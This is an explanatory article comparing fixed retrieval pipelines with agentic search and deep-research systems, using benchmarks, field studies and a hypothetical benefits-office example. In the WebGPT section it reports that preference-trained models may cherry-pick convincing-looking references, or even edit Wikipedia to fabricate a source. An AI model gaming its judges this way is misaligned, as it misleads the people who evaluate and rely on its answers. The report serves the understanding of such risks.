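# Agentic search and deep research compared with fixed retrieval pipelines

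## What a fixed retrieval pipeline is and what its boundary offers

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of writing, which also leaves many facts stored in its numerical weights, such as capitals, dates, tax rules and the plots of novels. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge. In closed-book answering, the model has no documents to search and relies on this knowledge alone. Parametric knowledge stops at the date of the training data, nobody can list its contents, and correcting an item in it usually takes further training.

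Many organisations connect a model to documents. In a fixed retrieval pipeline, code looks up passages in a chosen collection and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. In model-directed search, the model controls when to search, what to search for, what to open and when to stop. A deep-research system is a product that runs such a search over many steps, often on the open web, and writes a report with citations. Model-directed search can reach material that nobody collected beforehand, but its knowledge boundary, the line between what a system may and may not draw on, is harder to locate. The fixed pipeline is a good standard of comparison because its boundary is fairly clear, though less clear than people often assume.

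### From question to answer

The standard fixed pipeline is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), where they joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office runs a chat service that answers questions from 500 staff-approved pages. A claimant types, "I have £12,000 in savings. Can I get the winter supplement?" The savings limit for that payment, given on page 212, is £10,000.

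1. Software prepares the corpus, the collection of documents that the system can search. It strips out headers, footers and page numbers and cuts the 500 pages into short passages, or chunks. Say there are 2,000 of them.
2. An embedding model, usually a language model itself, turns each passage into a vector, a long row of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The software stores vectors and passages in an index.
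3. When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The retriever, the search component, compares the question's vector with those in the index and returns the k closest passages, the "top k". With k set to 5, the passage from page 212 is probably among them.
5. Code puts the question, the five passages and an instruction to answer only from those passages into one prompt, the text that the model receives.
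6. The model writes that the claimant does not qualify, because the limit is £10,000. The service shows the answer with a link to page 212.

The conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities (DSK) describes much the same sequence in its guidance on RAG, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). Code assembles a new prompt for each question, and the model's weights don't change.

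The 2020 system worked a little differently at the end. It measured closeness by the inner product of two vectors (multiply them number by number, then add up the results) and turned the scores into a probability p(z | x) that passage z is the right one for question x. The language model supplied p(y | x, z), the probability of answer y given the question and that one passage. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the top k passages:

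p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

A passage that the retriever ranks highly therefore counts for more. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and retrieved five or ten per question in training. They trained the language model and the question encoder together and kept the passage vectors fixed. The pipelines that DSK describes put all the passages into one prompt instead of using a weighted sum.

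### Swapping the index

If the facts in an answer come from the index, a different index should give different answers. Lewis and colleagues tested this by using the same trained model with two indexes, built from Wikipedia snapshots from December 2016 and December 2018. They chose 82 world leader positions that had changed hands between those dates and asked the model about each, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?".

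| | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

The system was right about seven times in ten with a matching index and hardly ever right with the wrong year's index. This is good evidence that the documents, far more than the model's memory, determined the answers, though the test was small and covered only one kind of fact. Swapping documents changes the answers but doesn't make them reliable, since roughly three in ten were wrong even with the right snapshot. The 12% is hard to interpret because an encyclopedia from 2018 still mentions former presidents, and the system may have found them there. The language model also had only 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A larger model stores more knowledge of its own, so a builder cannot assume that the 2020 figures carry over.

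### Four properties of the boundary

A knowledge boundary can be listable, replaceable, inspectable and repeatable. These four properties matter to whoever is accountable for the system, and a system may have some without the others.

A boundary is listable when one can say what is inside it. The benefits office can print the titles and version dates of its 500 pages, which gives a lawyer something definite to approve. The lawyer can then strike out a page before any claimant gets an answer based on it. A listable boundary also makes access control possible. DSK points out that an operator can open parts of the database to some staff and close them to others, which is impossible for material inside the language model.

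The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) already runs a large public service of this kind, an assistant called GOV.UK Chat. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), it "exclusively draws on guidance published on GOV.UK". The site hosts over 700,000 pages, according to GDS's archived project description, *GOV.UK Chat*, and GDS's launch announcement, *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), puts the guidance at 80,000 pages. Because the corpus is defined by a rule rather than a list, an auditor would still want to know which pages the index held on the day of a disputed answer.

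The documents are replaceable, so changing them changes the answers. Suppose the savings limit rises to £15,000. Staff edit page 212, the software embeds its passages again, and the next claimant with £12,000 should get a yes. If a page is wrong, staff delete it and its passages from the index. DSK values this because an operator can find, correct and erase single entries in the database, while applying the same rights to data inside a language model remains a largely unsolved problem. The GOV.UK team valued it because its content changes often, and Government Digital Service judged RAG more accurate and relevant than fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the content. Staff also need to remove outdated documents. If an old leaflet in the corpus still gives £10,000, the retriever may return both figures, and the model then has to choose between them.

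People can inspect what crossed the boundary into the model, which helps them assign blame for a wrong answer. If a claimant complains of a wrong refusal and the office has kept the five passages, it can check page 212 first. If the page itself was wrong, the fault lies with whoever approved it. If the page was right but missing from the five, the retriever failed or the software cut the page badly. If the right passage was in the prompt and the answer contradicts it, the model is at fault. Similarly, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates preparation, retrieval, prompt assembly and generation in its test set-up so that researchers can trace a wrong answer to a stage. However, as DSK says, a record of sources explains what went into the model but not how the model got from there to its answer.

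The last property is repeatability, the ability to make the same run again. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran the same queries five times against several kinds of index with the random settings fixed, and every run returned the same documents in the same order. When they added 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920, on average only 80% of each query's original top 50 stayed in the top 50. That is about what one should expect if new documents compete on equal terms, because the old ones then made up 80% of the collection. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. On the same collection, any two of the three models tested shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50. To repeat last month's search, the benefits office therefore needs a dated copy of its corpus and a note of which embedding model it used.

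The model's writing is harder to repeat. At "temperature 0", a language model always takes the most probable next piece of text, so in theory its output for a given prompt should never vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the output of models behind providers' interfaces still varies. The main reason, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that providers handle requests in batches whose size changes with server load. The office may therefore get a different answer even if it saves the exact prompt and sends it again.

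### Answers from memory

All four properties concern the corpus, but an answer doesn't have to come from it. The model can ignore a retrieved passage and answer from its parametric knowledge, and the two kinds of answer look alike to a reader.

As early as 2020, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the test questions in the Natural Questions dataset for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero on these questions, and Lewis and colleagues count the difference as an advantage. To someone auditing the pipeline's boundary, it looks more like a leak from the model's memory, although some of those answers may have rested on clues in the passages. Memory and documents can even mix within a sentence. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, a retrieved passage influenced the first word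 of a book title, but no particular passage seemed to matter for the rest. Given only the words "The Sun", the language model without retrieval completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*.

The usual remedy is the step 5 instruction to answer only from the passages. DSK suggests such an instruction but concedes that current technology does not always keep the model's own facts out. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how well models follow one. They first questioned six models and kept only the answers that stayed the same across several phrasings, treating these as the model's beliefs. Then they gave each model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and told the model to set its own beliefs aside. Every model scored lower when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025 and the only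 proprietary one in the test, had the largest drop, about 31 percentage points between agreeing and absurd passages.

The 31-point drop probably overstates the danger for a benefits office, which would not publish an absurd passage such as one that attributes the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. But plausible contradictions of what the model had learned also lowered the scores, and a rule that has just changed is that kind of contradiction. Conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, which is a reason to have the service quote page 212 before it explains anything.

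The risk also varies by topic. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and follow the supplied text when their confidence is low. If that holds for the benefits office, answers about an obscure local rule are fairly safe. Answers about a well-known national limit that changed last month are at greater risk. Page 212 may now give the limit as £15,000, but the model may still refuse people with £12,000. The office can find out how often this happens only by deliberately changing documents and checking the answers.

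GOV.UK Chat gives some idea of what a well-run fixed pipeline achieves. The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot's accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The official user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, still asks people to double-check answers because AI tools can hallucinate (state false things with confidence). The 90% score does not show which answers came from the model's memory or which were wrong because the retriever missed a page.

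A fixed pipeline can miss relevant pages because of its design. Suppose page 340 of the benefits office's corpus exempts recent inheritances from all savings limits but never mentions the winter supplement. A claimant's question about the supplement does not resemble that page, so the retriever leaves it out of the five it returns. DSK describes how passages can be logically related yet far apart in the index. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says that a fixed pipeline retrieves once and generates once. The model therefore cannot request what is missing, a limit that *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) connects with invented answers when the passages are inadequate. Builders can let the model send further queries of its own, but then the code no longer sets the steps.

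## How a model runs its own search

A model that can search more than once could find the inheritance exemption on page 340, which the benefits office's fixed pipeline missed. After reading on page 212 that the winter supplement has a savings limit, it could send a second query such as "exemptions from savings limits", which resembles page 340 more closely than the claimant's question did. Whether it does depends on its training and instructions.

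### The loop

In model-directed search, the model writes either an action or a final answer at each turn. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a page itself. The harness (the software and instructions around the model) carries out each action and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before writing more.

1. The harness puts the question, the instructions and a list of permitted actions into the context.
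2. The model reads the context, usually writes some reasoning, and chooses an action: search, open a page, find text in a page, or answer.
3. The harness carries out the action and appends the result. For a search, the result is a list of passages or links.
4. If the model's text contains no valid action, the harness appends a note to that effect.
5. The run ends if the model has answered or has used up its allowance of actions. Otherwise the loop goes back to step 2.

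Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, print a version of this loop as a 23-line algorithm with search as the only tool. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give a more compact description. Call each action a and each result o, for observation. The context at step t is then

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

and the model picks its next action with probability π(a_t | c_t). Any page that the model has read so far can therefore influence its next query, whereas the query in a fixed pipeline depends on the question alone.

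### One question in five steps

Yao and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. The question is how high the land is in the area reached by the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building.

| Step | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "Colorado orogeny" | Opening sentences about mountain building in and around Colorado, with no mention of an eastern sector |
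| 2 | Find "eastern sector" on that page | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Search "High Plains" | The name can mean either of two regions |
| 4 | Search "High Plains (United States)" | From east to west, the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | Answer | 1,800 to 7,000 feet |

The question does not contain the words "High Plains". Someone who knew the region's geology could have searched for them at once, but someone relying on the documents could not have written the third step's query before reading the first page. The fourth query required background knowledge, even in this tidy example, because none of the text returned by then mentions the United States and the writer had to know already that Colorado is there.

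The example is tidy because Yao and colleagues wrote it by hand for the model to imitate. Builders should expect the kinds of failures that occurred in the model's own runs. Of the failed HotpotQA runs that the researchers read, 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful. Another 47% failed because of faulty reasoning, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. According to *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), search agents still tend to repeat themselves, alternating between rewriting a query heavily and resubmitting an old one. They add or drop single words only in the early steps. A harness can at least detect a repeated query and return the stored results instead of searching again.

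### How models learned to search

OpenAI built an early version of the loop on its language model GPT-3. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the model a text-only browser with commands to run a Bing search, follow a link, find text in a page, scroll, quote a passage and stop. GPT-3 had never seen these commands, so the researchers recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 judgements on which of two answers people preferred, and trained a second model to predict those preferences. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

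WebGPT kept much less of its history than the loop above. At every step, the harness gave the model a new summary of the current state. The model then wrote its answer from only the question and the passages it had quoted while searching, without access to anything else it had read.

ReAct got a model to run a search loop without training it to, but did not make it good at searching. Yao and colleagues put six worked examples like the Colorado one into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, and let it continue in the same pattern. They added written reasoning between actions, which raised exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA from 25.7% to 27.4%. The same model scored 29.4% when it reasoned step by step without searching, although searching did help on a second test, which asked the model to verify claims.

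Reinforcement learning deals with this more directly. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Jin and colleagues applied this to search with a very simple score:

r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

Here x is the question and y is the whole run, including the searches. EM (exact match) is 1 if the model's final answer a_pred matches the reference answer a_gold and 0 otherwise. A penalty keeps the trained model from drifting too far from the original one. Training included no examples of good searches. During roughly the first 100 training steps, the model's outputs became shorter as it dropped filler words, and after that it searched increasingly often. On a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia, the larger of the two models tested reached an average accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 30.4%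 for a fixed pipeline with the same retriever.

A run contains both the model's own text and the passages that the search engine returned, and ordinary training would adjust the model to produce both. Jin and colleagues excluded the retrieved passages from the training calculation, which mattered a great deal. When they left the passages in, average accuracy was 34.3%.

*ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month, also trained models to search without giving them reasoning steps to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the search engine's quality strongly influences how training goes, and that learning is more stable with a strong engine.

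Companies were already selling deep-research systems by then. Google released Deep Research for its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI released a product of the same name in February 2025.

### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the model is being trained on the Colorado question. In one run it finds both pages and answers correctly. In another it searches once, ignores the results and gives the same answer from parametric knowledge. Both runs score 1. A third run finds the right pages but scores 0 because it words the answer differently from the reference. This is common enough to matter, since 29% of the failed ReAct runs gave a right answer that did not match the reference precisely.

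So the exact-match score rewards only a correct final string. The model gets no extra reward for choosing a reliable page over a poor one, citing the page it used, or stopping after one search when one was enough. For someone who has to audit a knowledge boundary, the most serious omission is that the score doesn't favour documents over memory. If memory and Wikipedia agree on most of the training questions, the model also gets little practice at following a document that contradicts its memory, which the benefits office needs it to do when a savings limit changes.

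A long report can't be scored by comparing it with a single correct answer, so training on reports needs some other score. WebGPT's score came from the preferences of people who compared answers and could see the supporting quotations. Nakano and colleagues concede that this encourages the model to cherry-pick references that look convincing to the judges, even when they do not represent the evidence fairly. They also warn that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. WebGPT could only send queries and follow existing links, and its developers judged the risk very low.

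### Code between the results and the model

In a simple loop, everything a search returns goes into the context. Much of it is irrelevant, and the customer pays for all of it. *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use Claude, describes a newer method called dynamic filtering. The model writes a short program that runs the search, filters the results, and passes only the filtered results to the context. Anthropic offers this in tool versions dated February 2026 or later.

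This saves money, but it adds a selection step that the model writes anew in each run. In the benefits example, the model might write a filter that keeps only paragraphs containing "winter supplement". If the search returned page 340, the filter would discard it, because that page never mentions the supplement. The model would then make the same mistake as the fixed pipeline, even though the search had found the right page. Developers can set the tool to omit the unfiltered results from the response they receive, but the default setting includes them, which allows developers to diagnose such an error.

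The developer has more control over how many searches the model runs than over what it searches for. The developer can set a maximum number of searches, and failed searches count towards it. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several companies or products can take ten or more.

### When chat products search

Laboratory tests reveal little about how often people's everyday chatbots search, or for what. To study real use, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected chat histories from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The participants, found through a recruitment site, donated histories they had requested under European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of their personal data. The 171,264 conversations include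 the search queries, results and cited links where the platform exports them. ChatGPT accounts for 84% of the conversations, and the findings on the other three platforms rest on about 100 people each.

Over the whole period, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of exchanges and Claude in just under 3%, with the other two platforms in between. The share rose steadily on all four. Travel, weather and shopping questions led to searches most often, while programming and mathematics questions rarely did. Models built to reason at length before answering searched more than other models, so part of the rise probably comes from people moving to newer models.

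The platforms are hard to compare directly because their users ask different things. Amani and colleagues therefore sent the same 1,000 opening prompts to one model from each company through its API. They chose the prompts from the ChatGPT histories, taking 500 that had originally led to a search and 500 that had not. When a model searched, they reran the prompt on that model with search switched off. A judge model scored the answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 5.

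| Model | Prompts on which it searched | Accuracy with search | Accuracy on the same prompts without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

In the first column, one model searched the web for 14% of the questions and another for 83% of the same questions. Changing models may therefore change how often answers draw on documents at all.

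The accuracy scores need more caution. Each row covers a different set of prompts, so the rows cannot be used to rank the models. The judge was also fairly imprecise. In a check of 30 answers, its accuracy score came within one point of the human score only 67% of the time. Gains of half a point or more for three of the models are probably real, while Claude's small loss is better read as no clear benefit from searching so much. With search, Claude's answers became somewhat more complete but somewhat less relevant.

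Models scored higher on prompts where they did not search, and Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising when they don't need the web. That may be right, but the researchers did not run those prompts with search forced on, so the prompts may simply have been easier.

### Instructions or model?

A chat product's harness usually includes written rules about when to search, so the large differences might come from the rules rather than the models. To separate the two, Amani and colleagues took the search rules from published copies of three OpenAI models' instructions and gave each model the others' rules. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led each model to search.

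| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

The choice of model affected searching more than the wording of the rules did. GPT-5.3-chat's more conservative rules cut o4-mini's searches by about a quarter. The o4-mini rules include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing", but they only raised the number of prompts on which GPT-5.3-chat searched from 140 to 169. The rules came from published copies that outsiders had extracted from the products. The test covers one company's models, so it does not explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, anyone who plans to control searching through the prompt alone should measure the effect. Anthropic's documentation says that prompts can steer Claude's searching, but it recommends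 the maximum-searches setting for enforcing a limit.

### Where the query words come from

In the Colorado example, the important new words came from a page. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), a study of more than 14 million search requests by agents, defines a measure of how often this happens, called the Context-driven Term Adoption Rate. It is the fraction of words new since the previous query that appear in results the model had already received. Moving from "Colorado orogeny" to "High Plains" gives a rate of 1, because both new words were on the page. Adding "United States" gives 0. A high rate doesn't prove that the model took the words from the results, since it may have known them already.

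The donated conversations differ from the textbook pattern. In the first round of queries, about 80% of the words could come from the earlier conversation and about 30% from the latest prompt (the two categories evidently overlap). Amani and colleagues report in their main text that queries in later rounds draw increasingly on earlier search results, but their appendix shows that this varies by platform. On ChatGPT and Claude, the conversation remained the main source in later rounds, and search results contributed only marginally. Grok was the exception and drew substantially on its search results. DeepSeek is missing from this comparison because its exported histories do not show its queries. The share of words found in neither the conversation nor the results, which presumably came from the model's own knowledge, was small but grew as a search went on.

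In ordinary chat, models may run too few searches to learn much from the pages they find. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, so those queries could not draw on each other's results. Claude sent one at a time, which at least makes it possible to base a query on what an earlier one found. When the models were used through their programming interfaces, only GPT-5.3-chat still sent parallel queries, so this behaviour seems to depend on the harness as well as the model.

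Queries became more specific over successive rounds, with more exact dates, places and names. *A Picture of Agentic Search*, by contrast, found that agents often repeat earlier queries. The two studies looked at different systems, and a commercial chatbot may be better at avoiding repetition.

### Which sites come back, and which get the credit

The model writes the query, but the platform's search engine determines which pages it can read. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT's engine returned about 14 links per query and DeepSeek's about 5. The ten most frequent domains accounted for 21% of all results on ChatGPT and 32% on Grok, with Reddit and YouTube at the top. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from those of the other three platforms.

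The paper contradicts itself on whether Claude's results included Reddit and YouTube. The main text says both were completely absent, but an appendix lists them among the sites that dominate on all four platforms. The same appendix puts programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow at the top of Claude's list. Some of this surely reflects what Claude's users ask about, but the engines also favoured different sites when all the models received the same 1,000 prompts.

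Most of the returned links do not appear in the finished answer. ChatGPT cited 13% of them, Grok under 2% and DeepSeek 34%. The cited links are therefore a poor guide to what the search returned.

To trace the sources of answers, Amani and colleagues split them into single claims and had a model check each claim against the text of the pages. On 30 examples, this check agreed with human readers 93% of the time. Between 30% and 46% of claims were supported by the citation placed directly after them. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. Amani and colleagues treat this as a failure to give credit. That may often be right, but a matching page does not prove that the answering model took the claim from it, because the fact may have come from the model's training data.

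At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search returned, and these presumably came from the model's memory. They were also the least accurate. On ChatGPT they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the citation next to them and 3.33 for claims backed only by an uncited page.

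## Who writes the queries and how open the corpus is

ChatGPT and Claude write their own queries and search the open web. Products usually combine these two features, but a model can search repeatedly without having the whole web to search. Query autonomy is how much of the searching the model controls. Corpus openness is how far the searchable material extends beyond a collection that someone has chosen and can list. A builder can increase either without the other, and each weakens a different part of the knowledge boundary.

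### Four combinations

A fixed query on a closed corpus is classic RAG, such as the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues.

A fixed query can also go to the open web. The benefits office's code could send each claimant's question unchanged to a commercial search engine and put the first five pages it returns into the prompt. The model would not influence the search, but nobody at the office would have approved the pages.

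Model-directed search also works on a closed corpus, such as the Wikipedia snapshot that Jin and colleagues used. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues) describes a harness built on a company's existing search system that gives a model tools to search, open documents, find text in them and summarise. With this harness, the model correctly answered 92% of the questions on FinanceBench, a test about company finances, which was within two percentage points of the result when it received the right evidence directly.

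Model-directed search on the open web is the design of the Deep Research products from Google and OpenAI.

| | Listable | Replaceable | Inspectable | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query, closed corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes, a few passages per answer | The search, yes; the wording of the answer, not always |
| Fixed query, open web | No | No | Yes, if the code saves the pages | Same query, but results may change |
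| Model-directed search, closed corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the harness saves the whole run | Each single search, yes; the sequence of searches, no |
| Model-directed search, open web | No | No | Only as far as the provider returns the results | Neither the queries nor the results |

Whether an organisation can list and correct the documents being searched depends on the corpus, regardless of whether code or a model does the searching. The benefits office can list and correct its own pages, but it cannot list every page on the web or correct another organisation's page. It can block a site, but that only removes material.

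Letting the model direct the search mainly makes it harder to predict and reproduce which part of the corpus it reads. With a fixed pipeline, the office can run the retriever on a question in advance and see which five passages the model will receive. When the model directs the search, the usual variation in its output matters more, because one different word early on may lead to a different query, page and answer. If the index is frozen, an investigator can still rerun the saved queries and expect the same results.

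### Between closed and open

Many companies let a model search email, shared files and customer records through connectors, which are programs that pass a query to each system and return the matches. The company owns the material and could in principle list it. But staff edit records all day, and each employee has permission to open different ones, so any list is accurate only for one person at one moment. The company can still replace a document easily, but it will have difficulty repeating last month's search unless it has kept old versions.

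A cached copy of the web is more open than that. The model searches a very large number of saved pages. The pages don't change, so searches are repeatable, but nobody has vetted them one by one.

### Deep research on a frozen corpus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that a deep-research agent can work without the live web. It starts from BrowseComp, 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but deliberately hard to find. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, and has three authors, one of them an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is a work on the science of bread. BrowseComp came with no documents, so Chen, Ma and colleagues had to build a corpus.

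1. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model, and told it to search the web for pages that supported each clue. It produced evidence for 1,142 questions.
2. They downloaded those pages and dropped 137 questions for which at least one page failed to download.
3. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the text that justified each clue and confirmed that the documents together answered the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. 830 questions passed.
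4. To make the right documents harder to find, the researchers had another model split each question into about seven simpler queries. They downloaded up to 100 Google results for each query and added those pages to the corpus.

The finished corpus has 100,195 documents of about 5,200 words each. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents, which are the ones needed to answer it. Of these, 2.9 are gold documents, which contain the answer.

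Chen and colleagues then paired language models with retrievers. The simplest retriever was BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The others were embedding models: three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and ReasonIR, which was trained for questions that require reasoning. They paired most of the language models with BM25 and with the largest Qwen3 retriever. Each search returned the openings of five documents, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows a selection of the pairings.

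| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Searches per question | Accuracy with the largest Qwen3 retriever | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 70.1% | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 25.9 | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 7.4 | 28.7% | 6.0 |
| Search-R1 (32B) | 3.9% | 1.8 | 10.4% | 1.7 |

The models that searched most were generally the most accurate. The better retriever helped every model and slightly reduced the number of searches. Finding the documents was much harder than using them. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% with the better retriever and 93.5% when the researchers put all the labelled documents in its prompt.

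The same data show the effect of changing who writes the query while keeping the corpus and retriever the same. Chen and colleagues sent each complete question as a single query, as a fixed pipeline would. With the largest Qwen3 retriever, the top 5 results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents and the top 100 contained 47.7%. GPT-5's own searches found 79.0% of the evidence documents in a similar number of results. They returned five results each, or at most about 109 documents per question on average. The gap would probably be smaller on everyday questions, since BrowseComp's questions were written to defeat a simple search.

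The corpus is a fixed set of files, so other researchers can change it and state exactly what they changed. *RIVO* (2026) describes a version with 30,206 added documents, which brings the total to 130,401 documents and about 1.8 gigabytes.

Chen and colleagues knew the questions and answers when they assembled the documents. Most real projects don't have that information in advance. The benefits office, for example, has to choose its pages before claimants ask anything. The benchmark shows that model-directed search can run well on a frozen corpus that contains the evidence, but not that a builder can assemble such a corpus beforehand.

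### Later scores and what the model reads

Scores have risen quickly. Tevatron's results table for the benchmark lists a best score of 80.0% among entries up to February 2026. In March, the search company LightOn (2026) claimed 87.6% with its own small retriever. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score so far, 94.9%, for GPT-5.4 with an average of 16.8 searches. Small models have improved too. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on part of the benchmark answered 48.8% of 150 held-out questions.

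Different models judged these answers, so small differences in score mean little. Three judges gave the same 2025 GPT-5 run 70.1%, 71.7% and 73.0%, a spread of about three points, which is too small to explain the rise of almost 25 points.

Part of the rise comes from the harness. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on the same index with three harnesses. Accuracy was 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%, with an average of 4.5, 12.1 and 16.8 searches respectively. An auditor who knows only the model and the corpus therefore cannot tell how widely the system will search.

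A document in the search results may also go unread. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a carefully tuned BM25 retriever, and the model scored 83.1%. Each query ranked up to 1,000 documents but at first showed the model excerpts from five. The model could then look further down the list or open a document. The rankings included 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model saw excerpts from 73.6% and opened or cited only 58.9%. An auditor who counted every ranked document as read would greatly overstate what the model saw.

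Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, increased query autonomy further by removing the retriever. Their agent searches the raw files with ordinary commands such as grep, which finds every line that contains a given piece of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with these commands, compared with 69.0% with the largest Qwen3 retriever, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The corpus remained a folder of files that anyone could list. A single search also became easier to repeat, because grep finds the same lines in the same files and the builder doesn't have to record the version of an embedding model.

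### A closed corpus that nobody has read

People could check the closed corpora discussed so far. ClimbMix, a frozen collection of 553 million documents, is harder to check. NVIDIA assembled it for training language models, using software to group and filter the text. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned it into a test for search agents. They took questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other sets and kept those for which they could verify every clue within ClimbMix.

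Only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions passed the evidence check, and the researchers had to edit 43 of those. Even an enormous copy of the web may therefore lack the full evidence for most very difficult questions. The check was strict enough that one unsupported clue could exclude a question, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary questions.

On the 80 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% when it could search the closed corpus and 52.5% without search.

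Every document in ClimbMix has an identifier, so the corpus can be listed, but looking at each document for one second would take more than 17 years. A lawyer could approve the rules the software used to select documents, or search for particular material that worries them, but could not approve the contents as they could with 500 pages about benefits.

Replacing the whole collection is simple, but correcting one fact in it is difficult because many documents repeat the same facts. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues identified about 96 relevant documents per question across the full test. GPT-6.1 Sol reached its 85.0% while retrieving only 12.1% of the relevant documents for those questions. If staff delete the page that supplied a false claim for an answer, other pages may well supply it next time.

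Even a completely closed corpus can therefore lose much of the practical value of listing and replacing if it is very large. It still has two advantages over the live web. An investigator can repeat a saved query, because an organisation can afford to store the 559-gigabyte index. The investigator can also check whether a particular document was in the corpus on the day of a disputed answer.

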